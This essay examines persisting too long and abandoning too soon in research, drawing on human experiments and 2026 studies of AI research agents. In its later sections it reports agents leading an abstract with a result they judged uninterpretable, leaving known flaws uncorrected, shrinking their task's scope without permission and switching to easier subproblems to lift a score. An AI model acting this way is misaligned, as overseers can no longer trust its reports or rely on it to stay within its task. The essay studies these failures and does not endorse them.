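Stubbornness that helps a field may or may not be reasonable for the stubborn person. Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul note in *Grit* (2019) that people often give up on difficult goals because setbacks make them lose confidence. Setbacks are evidence that they may fail, but evidence seldom determines exactly when someone should change their mind, and people can reasonably differ in how much they require. Morton and Paul argue that a persistent person may require more than an impartial observer would before concluding that further effort is hopeless. That person still shouldn't ignore the evidence, and whether it is reasonable to require more depends partly on the circumstances they usually face.

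In the worked example, even a viable line has a 41% chance of failing four months in a row, so a gritty team might not regard four failures as strong evidence against the line. Suppose the team refuses to lower its confidence until a viable line would have less than a one-in-five chance of failing that long. It will then work for up to eight months, and its average profit will fall from 1.14 to 0.19. That is a poor policy for this team, whose starting estimate was correct, but it might suit people who tend to give up too soon.

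If success is worth 40 to everyone together, stopping after four failures yields an average total of 5.87. Stopping after eight yields 6.85, almost exactly the best possible result, even though the team loses most of its own profit by persisting that long.

### Choosing whose interest to score

Anyone scoring decisions to stop therefore has to specify whose gains and losses count. Quitting after the fourth failure, rather than working another three months, is correct if only the team's count but premature if everyone's do. A funder who wants those three months of work shouldn't mark the team down for declining to do it at a loss. The funder could instead compensate the team for its average loss of 0.79, and there would still be a net gain overall.

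A score for the whole field must also account for what other researchers are doing. When ten chemists are using X-rays, the first to switch to models chooses a method that is half as likely to work, but raises the group's chance of success from 57.0% to 63.7%. In a group of three, the same switch would lower it from 35.6% to 34.8%. A reviewer who knows all the chemist's evidence but nothing about the rest of the group can't tell whether the switch raises or lowers the group's chance of success.

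Developers who run several AI agents on one problem, as Du and Chung did with their groups of six, can see what every agent is doing and assign the work accordingly. If they instead reward each agent for picking the method most likely to work, the agents may all choose the same one, with ten agents using X-rays, for example.

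## Persisting too long because of past spending

Suppose the battery team has spent four months and $200,000 on coatings. It commits the sunk-cost error if it continues because of that spending when the work's future prospects alone don't justify it. If the prospects are good but the team cites the $200,000 as its reason to continue, it has made the right choice and given a bad reason for it. If the prospects are poor but the team sincerely overrates them, continuing is wrong, but better estimates would correct the mistake.

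An evaluator can test for this error by holding the future prospects fixed, varying only the past spending, and seeing whether the choice changes. The prospects include the chance of success, its value, the cost of the remaining work, and what the team could do instead. Two teams with the same prospects should make the same choice, even if one has spent $2 million on the line of research and the other inherited it for nothing.

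*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a 1991 experiment that tested whether mice defend their young more aggressively when they have already put more into raising them. Some mothers nursed eight pups for eight days, then lost four of them a few hours before a strange male entered the cage. Other mothers had nursed only four pups from birth. Both groups now had four pups to defend, though the first had put about twice as much into its litter. The two groups were equally aggressive toward the male, while mothers who still had eight pups were more aggressive, so the mice were responding to how many pups they could lose rather than to how much they had already put in.

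The test is much harder to run on research, because money spent on a project usually changes the project.

### Good reasons that resemble the error

Suppose a project costs $10 million and its product will bring in $3 million. The project isn't worth starting. But if the team has already spent $9 million, it should finish, because spending another $1 million will bring in $3 million. The project as a whole still loses $7 million. If the product would bring in only $500,000, the team should stop. Past spending matters here only because it has reduced the cost of finishing.

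Switching also takes money and time. A team that leaves coatings for electrolytes has to buy equipment and learn new techniques, and it will have to repeat some of that if it comes back. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a hypothetical computer program that overestimates new projects, as people do, and always picks whichever option looks best. The program avoids the sunk-cost error, but it keeps switching projects and never finishes one.

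Past spending can also be informative. McAfee and colleagues (2007), whom the essay quotes, argue that a rational decision-maker can disregard the amount already spent only when the chance that the next step succeeds stays exactly constant. In the worked example, that chance falls from 8% in the first month to 4.3% in the fifth, so fruitless spending is a reason to stop. When a team has ten equally likely compounds to test, the chance of success rises with each failure. An observer therefore has to know how failure changes the chance of success before judging a team that grows more determined as its costs mount.

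Concern for reputation is harder to classify, because the harm from quitting would come in the future. A researcher who expects to lose a grant for quitting has a real reason to continue, although the funder may prefer that they stop. The sunk-cost error is also called the "Concorde fallacy", after the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. Yet the British government privately regarded the plane as a commercial disaster, and political and legal obstacles kept both governments from pulling out. The two countries may have wasted a great deal of money even though no official misjudged their own interests.

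### The classic experiments

Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the usual starting point. Some business students played an executive who gives $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions, while others inherited that decision from a predecessor. Both then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it go badly gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million.

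Every group in this experiment started from the same $10 million of past spending. Staw varied who had made the earlier decision and how it had turned out, so the result is about people standing by their own choices. It doesn't show that participants would have given more if the company had already spent $50 million.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied whether money had already been spent. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling such a plane, and it was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money to finish the plane. Another 60 read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee had suggested using its last $1 million to build the plane, and only 10 of them agreed.

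The difference between 85% and 17% is enormous, but the two groups weren't offered quite the same thing. The first would end up with a $10 million plane and the second with a $1 million plane, which might seem shoddy. To address this, Arkes and Blumer ran the second version again with a cost of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But these students had to pay ten times as much to finish as the first group did. In neither version could someone who had spent nothing get a $10 million plane by paying the last $1 million. The rival's better plane makes finishing look like a poor idea at almost any price, so past spending probably did influence many of the 41, though we can't tell how many.

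Two of their other experiments come closer to the ideal. In one, students imagined having bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, both non-refundable, and then finding that the trips fell on the same weekend. Although they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, 33 of the 61 picked Michigan. There was no group with equally priced tickets, so some of the 33 might have picked Michigan even if the prices had been the same.

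In the other experiment, which used real money, Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets to the first 60 people in line, randomly charging each person the full $15 or giving a discount of $2 or $7. Random pricing makes the buyers' prospects the same on average, as the test requires. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. But the differences were only just significant on one-tailed tests, and they disappeared in the second half of the season. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, which is odd if attendance depends on the amount spent.

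### How far the effect appears in real behaviour

Later attempts to reproduce Staw's result have had mixed success. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two in its entry for his paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, one failed and one mixed. The failed one, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found no escalation among 365 participants, who gave more money to the more promising projects. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

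Most of this evidence comes from asking people what they would do in an imaginary case. Evidence from real choices is scarcer and mixed. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then let them swap it for one that was plainly better. Even so, 23% kept the first lottery. People tend to overvalue whatever they own, however they got it, and Ronayne and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about a third of the effect. The rest is consistent with a sunk-cost effect in a minority of people.

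The evidence on effort is less clear. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes two preregistered experiments in which people were more likely to persist after they or a partner had put in effort. They were also more likely to persist when they believed the partner could see their decision. For mental effort, however, Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce an earlier effect, and a debate about whether mental work produces sunk-cost effects at all. This gap in the evidence matters here because a researcher's past investment is largely mental work.

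Some people seem to make the error, but less reliably than the plane case suggests. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a team is making it just because the team has persisted for a long time.

### Drug firms with one candidate

Companies can also persist too long for reasons that have little to do with past spending. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, a 2004 working paper, the economists Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established firms with small firms that had never brought a drug to market.

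The small firms were more likely to move a candidate from phase I, which mainly tests safety and dosage, to phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works. Yet their phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their phase II candidates went on to phase III or won approval. The small firms apparently set a lower standard for moving drugs to phase II, since they should have advanced fewer candidates if their drugs were merely weaker and judged by the same standard. The pattern was stronger among small firms with large cash reserves.

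Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this persistence to a conflict of interest. A manager whose firm has one viable drug may lose the firm by dropping it, while a manager with ten can move on to the next. Shareholders would often be better off if the first manager stopped and kept the cash. At least from the shareholders' point of view, then, these managers persisted beyond what the evidence justified, in real research with a great deal of money at stake. But this isn't evidence of the sunk-cost error. Testing for that would require comparing firms that had equally promising drugs and equally few alternatives but had spent different amounts on phase I.

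The right remedy depends on why a manager persists. Reminding the manager of a one-drug firm to ignore sunk costs won't help if the manager is continuing the project to avoid losing their job.

### Ten dead-end steps

Experimenters can come closer to the ideal test with AI agents, because an agent's past is text they can write. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional worlds, each described in at most a few dozen very short documents. In one question, the agent must find which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. A chain of four documents leads to the answer, while another chain starts from the event's organising committee and leads to nothing useful.

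Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its record with ten searches along the useless chain, as though it had already made them. For comparison, they gave the same agent a record of nearly the same length containing ten searches through irrelevant documents. In both cases, the agent then had a full budget of 12 searches and document openings, which the invented searches did not reduce. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

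| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
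| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

With no history, every model switched every time. A long record alone therefore reduced switching only for Qwen3-Next, by 13 points, and the dead-end content caused the rest of the decline. The declines in switching are statistically significant for every model except MiniMax M2.5, but modest for most models, given that these agents had just "spent" ten steps on the wrong trail.

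If the agents had been defending their own earlier choices, as Staw's students seemed to, they should have switched less often after their own work than after someone else's. Xiao and Yu tested this by presenting identical notes as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in any of the ten models they tried. The largest gap, 8 points for Qwen3-Next, was in the opposite direction and fell just short of significance. These results count against self-justification, but they don't entirely rule out a sunk-cost effect, because people also seem to persist for the sake of a partner's effort.

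An agent may keep searching the dead-end record because the record is full of names that look relevant, which explains the result at least as well as past investment does. Qwen3-Next already switched far less often after two dead-end steps, when it had invested very little. An agent that answered immediately, without searching, would also count as not having switched, even though its mistake would be stopping too early.

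In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had agents do the wasted work themselves by rigging the first five searches to favour the dead end. Qwen3-Next, which had looked the most stuck when given an invented history, made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs, but it switched away from the dead end in 24 of those. Opus 5 made a sixth search in 199 runs and switched in 85% of them. The experiment had no comparison group, and the few runs in which Qwen3-Next kept searching may have been unusual.

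### Executives and fishing nets

An earlier study, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), gave Staw's task to a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and found almost no escalation when the model decided alone. After a bad result, the model gave the division it had chosen $4.65 million of the $20 million, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the choice. After a good result, it gave the division about $14 million, whoever had chosen it. Like the participants in the failed replication, it put more money where results were better. As an adviser, it never endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest after a bad result in 500 trials.

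Pairs of models escalated in 46.2% of trials when one had the final say and the other advised, and in 99.2% when the two were peers who had to decide jointly.

These figures are weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect, though they would be alarming for anyone who runs research agents in teams. In every trial the pair was responsible for the first decision and the result was bad, so there is no comparison group with a different past. Two copies of one model might also agree on whatever either proposes first. The reported averages are inconsistent too. Barkett and colleagues give the consumer division's average share of the money as 46.2% with an adviser and 99.2% among peers, the same as the escalation rates. Given the group sizes, the overall average should then be about 73%, but they report 48.7%.

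In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the script also tied the executive's stock options to the division and mentioned a divorce and a child's college fees. These future stakes would give the executive a selfish reason to prop up the division, regardless of what the company had already spent.

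Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a game in which a player's prospects can be calculated. The player fills a net with one kind of sea animal, and the number of each kind available changes from turn to turn. Switching animals empties the net, so a nearly full net is a good reason to stay. Molinaro and colleagues calculated the point at which leaving becomes the better choice, taking this loss into account, and measured how far past it a player was still equally likely to stay or leave. A score of zero is ideal, a positive score means staying too long, and a negative score means leaving too soon.

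People averaged 3.17, so they stayed too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were close to them, at 2.49 and 2.67, and GPT-5 was more persistent, at 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animal in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so its score couldn't be measured. Only Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, left too readily. It scored −1.68 and filled about 20 nets, compared with 39 for people. It often gave answers that weren't among the options, so it may have left too readily only because it couldn't follow the task.

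Players with similar persistence scores can differ in judgement. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled only 34 nets. Molinaro and colleagues suggest this may be because it was worse at choosing where to go next. After leaving a poor goal, it picked the best alternative 90% of the time, compared with 95% for people. The game measures excess persistence well, but it can't identify the cause. A player might stick with a half-full net because of the effort already put into it, or because they misjudge how long the rest will take. The models tested are also older, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents that laboratories use now.

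### Running the test on research

In the fishing game, a computer can calculate the right time to leave, and in the fictional worlds, the experimenters know which trail is a dead end. Researchers don't know when to leave a line of research or whether it is a dead end. A group that has spent a year on a method also has a year's worth of results and skill, so comparing it with a group that has just started can't isolate the effect of past spending.

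With an AI research agent, a developer could get much closer by copying the agent at the moment of decision. The copies would have the same code, results and remaining budget, and would differ only in the record of how much the work had cost so far. However, a copy that reads that its failed tests cost $3,000 may reasonably assume they were more thorough than tests that cost $300, and so have more reason to give up. The record would therefore have to describe the tests in enough detail that their cost gave the agent no further information about them.

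A team can ask whether a newcomer who inherited everything it now has, including the data, the equipment and the half-finished work, would continue the research. If the newcomer would stop and the team wouldn't, the team may be persisting because of what it has already spent. It may also know something the newcomer doesn't, or be protecting its reputation, and it should be able to say which reason applies.

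The newcomer should also estimate the chance of success, because past spending can distort that estimate. When Arkes and Blumer asked students how likely the radar-blank plane was to succeed financially, those who had already spent money on it said 41% on average and those who hadn't said 34%. Part of that gap may arise because one group considered a $10 million plane and the other a $1 million one. But even a small overestimate can change a decision. In the worked example, the probability that the line is viable is 0.214 after four failures, and the team should stop. If the team overestimates that probability by the same proportion, it gets 0.259, which is just above the threshold, and it will work a fifth month while believing that it has ignored the four months already spent.

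## Stopping too soon

Premature abandonment means stopping when the evidence then available still favoured continuing. In the worked example, a team that quits after its first failed month makes this error, even if the line later proves hopeless, because another month has an expected gain of 1.39 and costs 1. To show that someone stopped too soon, an evaluator therefore needs a record of what they had seen and how much time and money they had left. Human researchers seldom keep such a record, but AI research agents produce one automatically, so their logs are a good place to look for this error.

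### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation, in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at the central question of their own unpublished paper. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the detector for unfamiliar tabular data. The other was about whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and credit for renting processors. It could always check its remaining time and money, and it could hand work to subagents that had no information about its failed attempts.

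In trial runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues blocked them from writing their papers for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

This didn't solve the problem. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped after five hours without testing the other two. The agent had also hoped to show that traits trained into a model would carry over to behaviours the model hadn't been trained on, but it gave up after an early test found no effect. The detector agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours.

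Each agent tried its boldest idea first and then moved on to weaker ones, so rejecting ideas on little evidence left it with the weakest. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, noted that the agent's ideas became narrower and duller with every rejection. Africa gave the paper 2 out of 6 (reject), and Viet Nguyen gave the detector paper 1 (strong reject). Yet both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ideas.

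Nguyen also wrote in the review that, from experience in the field, the internal signals the agent had tested don't work. So the agent was right about those signals, though its tests were too weak to justify much confidence. Its serious mistake was to conclude that no other signal could work either, and to stop looking with about 110 hours left.

### Both errors in one run

The detector agent gave up on its hypotheses quickly but stuck with its negative paper to the end, through ten rounds of automated review that each returned a "weak reject". In its final self-review, the agent objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is close to Nguyen's criticism. It responded to such objections by narrowing its claims and adding caveats.

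It had more than enough time and budget to start again. Its first search took fourteen hours, leaving time for seven more of that length, and it finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

The persona agent behaved similarly. After dropping its main goal, it repeated its negative finding on larger models. An automated reviewer gave the draft 3 out of 10, and a later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim, but the agent kept revising the same paper. Near the end, it ran one nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

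| Level | Detector agent | Persona agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses and methods | Rejected six approaches in fourteen hours | Dropped its main hypothesis after an early test and left two of three methods untried |
| The paper as a whole | Kept it through ten weak rejects | Kept it after a comparison overturned its main claim |

In each run, therefore, the agent made both errors. It dropped a hypothesis after a little bad news but kept working on the paper despite a great deal of it. A single persistence score for the whole run would average the two errors and might look normal. Telling such an agent to persevere could backfire, because it might spend longer polishing the weak paper. It needed to require more evidence before dropping a hypothesis and less before dropping the paper.

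The agents had some reason not to restart. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the automated reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, and a rejection from a reviewer that rejects everything is no reason to start again. One outside reviewing tool also recommended accepting early drafts. But the agents had the reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts, and the human graders later gave many of the same reasons.

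### How much two papers can show

The study covers only two questions, and the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing. No human researcher attempted the questions under the same six-day deadline, so we don't know how many ideas a person would have dropped.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. A software fault also reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the persona agent's five times, and each reset lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite having different numbers of them.

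They repeated the detector question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software. It too ran weak experiments and reported a negative result, but it had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and began testing one at scale only when most of the money was gone. Its tests were weak partly because it had spread its budget over too many ideas.

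Both models date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. The study is good evidence that capable agents could make these mistakes, but it can't show how often they did, or how often current agents do.

### Weak first tests

A failed test should lower confidence in an approach only to the extent that the test was likely to detect success. Suppose each of six approaches has a 20% chance of being sound, independently of the others, and each test would reveal a sound approach 30% of the time. The chance that at least one approach is sound is 74% before testing and still 62% after all six tests fail. If the tests detected sound approaches 90% of the time, it would fall to 14%. An agent that mistakes the weaker tests for the stronger ones will think it has almost ruled out all six approaches when it has learned very little.

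One run is a clear example of stopping too soon because the right answer is known. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks each, most of them drawn from published papers. In one task, an agent running on MiniMax M3 tested a method for guiding a robot that picks objects out of a bin. The published method succeeds 82–91% of the time. The agent shrank the images from 4,056 × 3,040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. Its version never succeeded. The agent listed these cuts among the reasons for the gap, but still concluded that the hypothesis was "falsified in its strong form".

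Agents can also drop ideas before testing them. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system in which some agents propose ideas and others review them. It reports that agent reviewers favour safe ideas with modest returns and can discard unlikely ideas that would matter greatly if they worked. The system's reviewers therefore rate an idea's likelihood and impact separately. An unlikely idea with exceptional impact gets 6 out of 9, the same as a likely idea with medium impact.

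The system's stopping rule may bring back some of the problem. The system stops refining an idea once the version number reaches the idea's score minus two, so an idea that scores 9 can reach a seventh version, while one that scores 3 stops at its first. Spending more work on ideas that start well is sensible if the scores are accurate, but it also creates the conditions for the hot stove effect, because a reviewer who underrates an idea at first will rarely see a better version of it.

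### Moving to an easier question

A researcher can stop work on a hard question without appearing to stop, by spending the remaining time on an easier one. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that had to recover hidden physical parameters in six problems and was scored on its average improvement over a reference method. By its fourth attempt, it was ahead of the reference on four problems, but a score of −12.1 on a fluid-flow problem brought the average down to −2.03. The agent noted that this problem dominated the result and made one more focused attempt at it. It then decided that the data were too limited and worked instead on a problem where it was already ahead, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by only 0.07, whereas reducing the fluid-flow deficit by a fifth would have raised it by 0.40.

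Fei and colleagues treat this as misallocated effort, and it probably was, since earlier attempts had improved the fluid-flow score from −56.5 to −12.1. But they don't show that further progress was possible, and if the agent was right about the data, it was right to move on.

Gradual drift of this kind may be less common than starting with the wrong question. Fei and colleagues found that agents chose a measure that didn't fit the research goal in 545 of 800 runs, and strayed from the original goal over time in 62. In the 545 runs, an agent may have persisted with work that could never answer the research question.

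### The pull of a finished report

An agent that has to deliver a report may describe a problem instead of solving it. In another of Fei and colleagues' tasks, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's energy load with a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the network had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet it opened its abstract with the 22.4% figure. It didn't retrain the network, which would have taken little effort and could have changed the conclusion. Fei and colleagues found that agents identified a serious flaw and left it uncorrected in 660 of the 800 runs.

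Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, saw the same thing in longer projects. They asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these projects. The agents had no time limit, and the experimenters relaunched them for up to five rounds if they stopped with work still to do. None of the 135 submissions met every condition.

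In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new way to model the forces between atoms. After many attempts to improve the method, it acknowledged that the method had missed the target for learning from little data and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper around these shortfalls and checked that its experimental records were complete.

Asking for more thorough work at the start may not be enough to keep an agent from stopping too soon. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent try to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts wildfires. They added a paragraph to the agent's instructions encouraging it to borrow mechanisms from other fields, but it still stopped after one shallow pass. Initial instructions also can't restart an agent that has finished, so they ran a separate monitoring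 program that could reopen the work.

In two reported runs, the monitor blocked an early stop. In one, the agent had settled on a candidate whose score was indistinguishable from the baseline's, and the monitor made it keep working. In the other, the monitor made the agent try combinations it had skipped, but the agent still kept the baseline. These anecdotes show that a monitor can force more searching, but not that the extra searching was worthwhile.

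### Counting early stops

Sun and colleagues list "premature abandonment" and "premature convergence on writing" among 22 kinds of failure they saw while running their system. They think pairing the working agent with a critic can fix both. Their list doesn't include how often each failure occurred. Fei and colleagues and Lee and colleagues do provide counts, but of rather different things.

| Study | What the agent did | Runs |
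|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Persisted on a dead-end path | 162 of 800 |
| Fei and colleagues | Gave up at the first sign of difficulty in carrying out the work | 129 of 800 |
| Lee and colleagues | Recorded an unmet requirement, or settled for a poor solution, instead of fixing the problem | 34 of 64 |
| Lee and colleagues | Reduced the scope of the work without permission | 21 of 64 |

The second row is mostly not about dropping a line of research, so the first two rows are not good evidence that persisting too long is slightly more common than stopping too soon. Fei and colleagues' example for that row is an agent that stated a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and ended its run after about 65 seconds. Their example of persisting on a dead end is an agent that kept loading a document as images until the software crashed. Neither agent was weighing evidence about a hypothesis.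 The robot-gripping run, in which the agent wrongly rejected a working method, is their example of a third category, misjudging what is feasible. They count another 51 runs in which agents mistook technical faults for failures of the method.

GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.7-Max accounted for 67 of the 129 early stops, while Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, accounted for only seven. An AI judge assigned the labels. It agreed fairly well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for these two categories than in those for most others. Each run had a four-hour limit, so some agents may have stopped because they were short of time.

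Lee and colleagues' counts come from people reading 64 runs. They are a closer measure of premature abandonment, because the agents had no deadline and had often noted what was missing. But nobody had carried out these projects before, so some of the conditions may have been impossible to meet, and an agent that stopped after many serious attempts may have been right to stop. The study includes newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but doesn't break down the 34 cases by model.

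Simply making agents work longer may not help. When Lee and colleagues compared different projects by the same agent, longer runs did not tend to meet more of the conditions. Harder projects may take longer, which could hide a benefit from persistence. Or the agents may have spent the extra hours as the detector agent did, revising a paper that needed replacing.

### Researchers who change direction

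*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., *Nature*, 2025), the best-known large study of human researchers, seems to suggest that moving on is usually a mistake. It measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' previous work, and found that the further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had on average. This penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new areas.

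The penalty doesn't show that those researchers were wrong to move. Judging that requires comparing the new work with what the same person would have produced by staying. Suppose 7% of papers by researchers who stay in their area become highly cited, compared with 3% of papers by those who move far away. A researcher whose old line had little left to discover might have had only a 1% chance of writing a highly cited paper by staying. Moving would raise that chance to 3%, but the new paper would still count toward the lower rate for those who move. Researchers whose work is going well have less reason to leave, so those who move may disproportionately be people with poor prospects where they were.

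Outside events such as a pandemic partly deal with this problem, because they can prompt a move by someone whose old work was going well. But a pandemic also changes the value of staying and of moving, and researchers still choose whether to respond. An early paper on a new disease may be very useful to others even if it gets fewer citations than its author's usual work. Published papers also give an incomplete picture of persistence, because a researcher who spends three more years on a dead line and publishes nothing doesn't lower the average for those who stayed.

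Nor is a pivot in this sense necessarily an abandonment. A chemist who writes one paper on electrolytes may still be working on coatings.

The study is more useful as evidence that changing fields sets researchers back. A team that expects to be as productive with electrolytes as it was with coatings will overrate the alternative and may leave coatings too soon. In the worked example with many untried lines, adding a penalty of 0.5 for opening a new line raised the time worth giving each one from one month to two, so a team that overlooked the penalty would quit a month too early each time.

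## What a failed experiment shows

An experiment can fail even though the idea behind it is right. Suppose the battery team programs a charger to run a new routine that should make cells last longer, but after 500 charges the cells have lost as much capacity as cells charged the usual way. The routine may not work, but a bug could also have left the charger running the old routine, the meter may be too coarse to register the gain, or the team may have tested too few cells to tell a small gain from chance.

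The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no experiment in physics can refute a single hypothesis in isolation. A physicist derives a prediction from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions, including the theories behind the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that this refuted Newton's system as a whole. Physicists could have kept the particle hypothesis by changing other assumptions, such as how matter attracts and repels the particles.

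Duhem thought that a physicist with a faulty theory "resembles the doctor and not the watchmaker." A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body. He thought the physicist must therefore rely on good sense to decide what to give up. Biot, for example, had defended the theory that light is made of particles with one correction after another, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic alone didn't require him to.

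Laudan later replied that arguments like Duhem's are either true but harmless or dramatic but false. Duhem's point still matters to a team about to drop an idea because of one failed test. The team can make its good sense more precise by estimating how likely each assumption is to be wrong.

### Dividing the blame

Suppose the charging idea has a 0.4 chance of being right. If it is right and the software works, the test will detect the gain 80% of the time (the test's power). If the idea is wrong, working software will produce a false success 5% of the time. Half of first versions of the software are broken, and a broken version shows no gain whether or not the idea is right.

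The test therefore fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the idea is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 if it is wrong. After one failure, the probability that the idea is right is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.975} = 0.29$$

If the team knows that the software worked, the same failure is much stronger evidence:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.95} = 0.12$$

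With the earlier threshold of 0.25, the team should continue after an unchecked failure but stop if a check shows that the software was sound. If the check finds a bug, the team has learned nothing about the idea and should return to its earlier probability of 0.4. Before anyone checks, there is about a three-in-five chance that the software is broken, a one-in-three chance that it works and the idea is wrong, and a one-in-twenty chance that it works but the test missed a real gain.

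| What the team has seen | Probability that the idea is right |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.40 |
| One failure, software unchecked | 0.29 |
| Two failures with separately written, unchecked software | 0.20 |
| Three such failures | 0.13 |
| One failure, software sound | 0.12 |

One checked failure thus provides about as much evidence as three unchecked ones, but only if the faults in the unchecked ones are unrelated. Running the same broken software three times would add no evidence.

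The decision depends on how often first versions are broken. If fewer than about 35% were broken, a single unchecked failure would bring the probability below 0.25. For AI agents, assuming that half are broken may not be too pessimistic. Fei and colleagues found that the code didn't match the method described in the report in 72.1% of their 800 runs. In 52.5%, an experiment presented as testing a hypothesis didn't test it. However, not every mismatch hides a real effect, and some create false successes, so neither figure is exactly the rate the team needs.

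### A modification lost twice

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes an agent that dropped a promising technique because of its own bugs. The company gave 18 models the nanoGPT speedrun, which is to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible. Across 153 runs, the agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and had to improve it without internet access. The human record was 2,600 steps. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, and the best Grok 4.5 run reached 3,120.

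Grok 4.5 tried row normalisation, which rescales each row of a matrix to a common size, and lost the technique twice "because of its own scaling bugs". A scaling bug can hide any benefit by making every training step too large or too small. Prime Intellect's one-sentence account shows that a technique can be lost this way, but it doesn't describe the bugs or estimate how many training steps row normalisation would have saved.

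The second failure here should have counted for much less than the one in the table, because the same agent wrote the code both times and made the same kind of mistake. Kirgis and colleagues also found that an agent that drops its early ideas too readily may have only weaker ones left.

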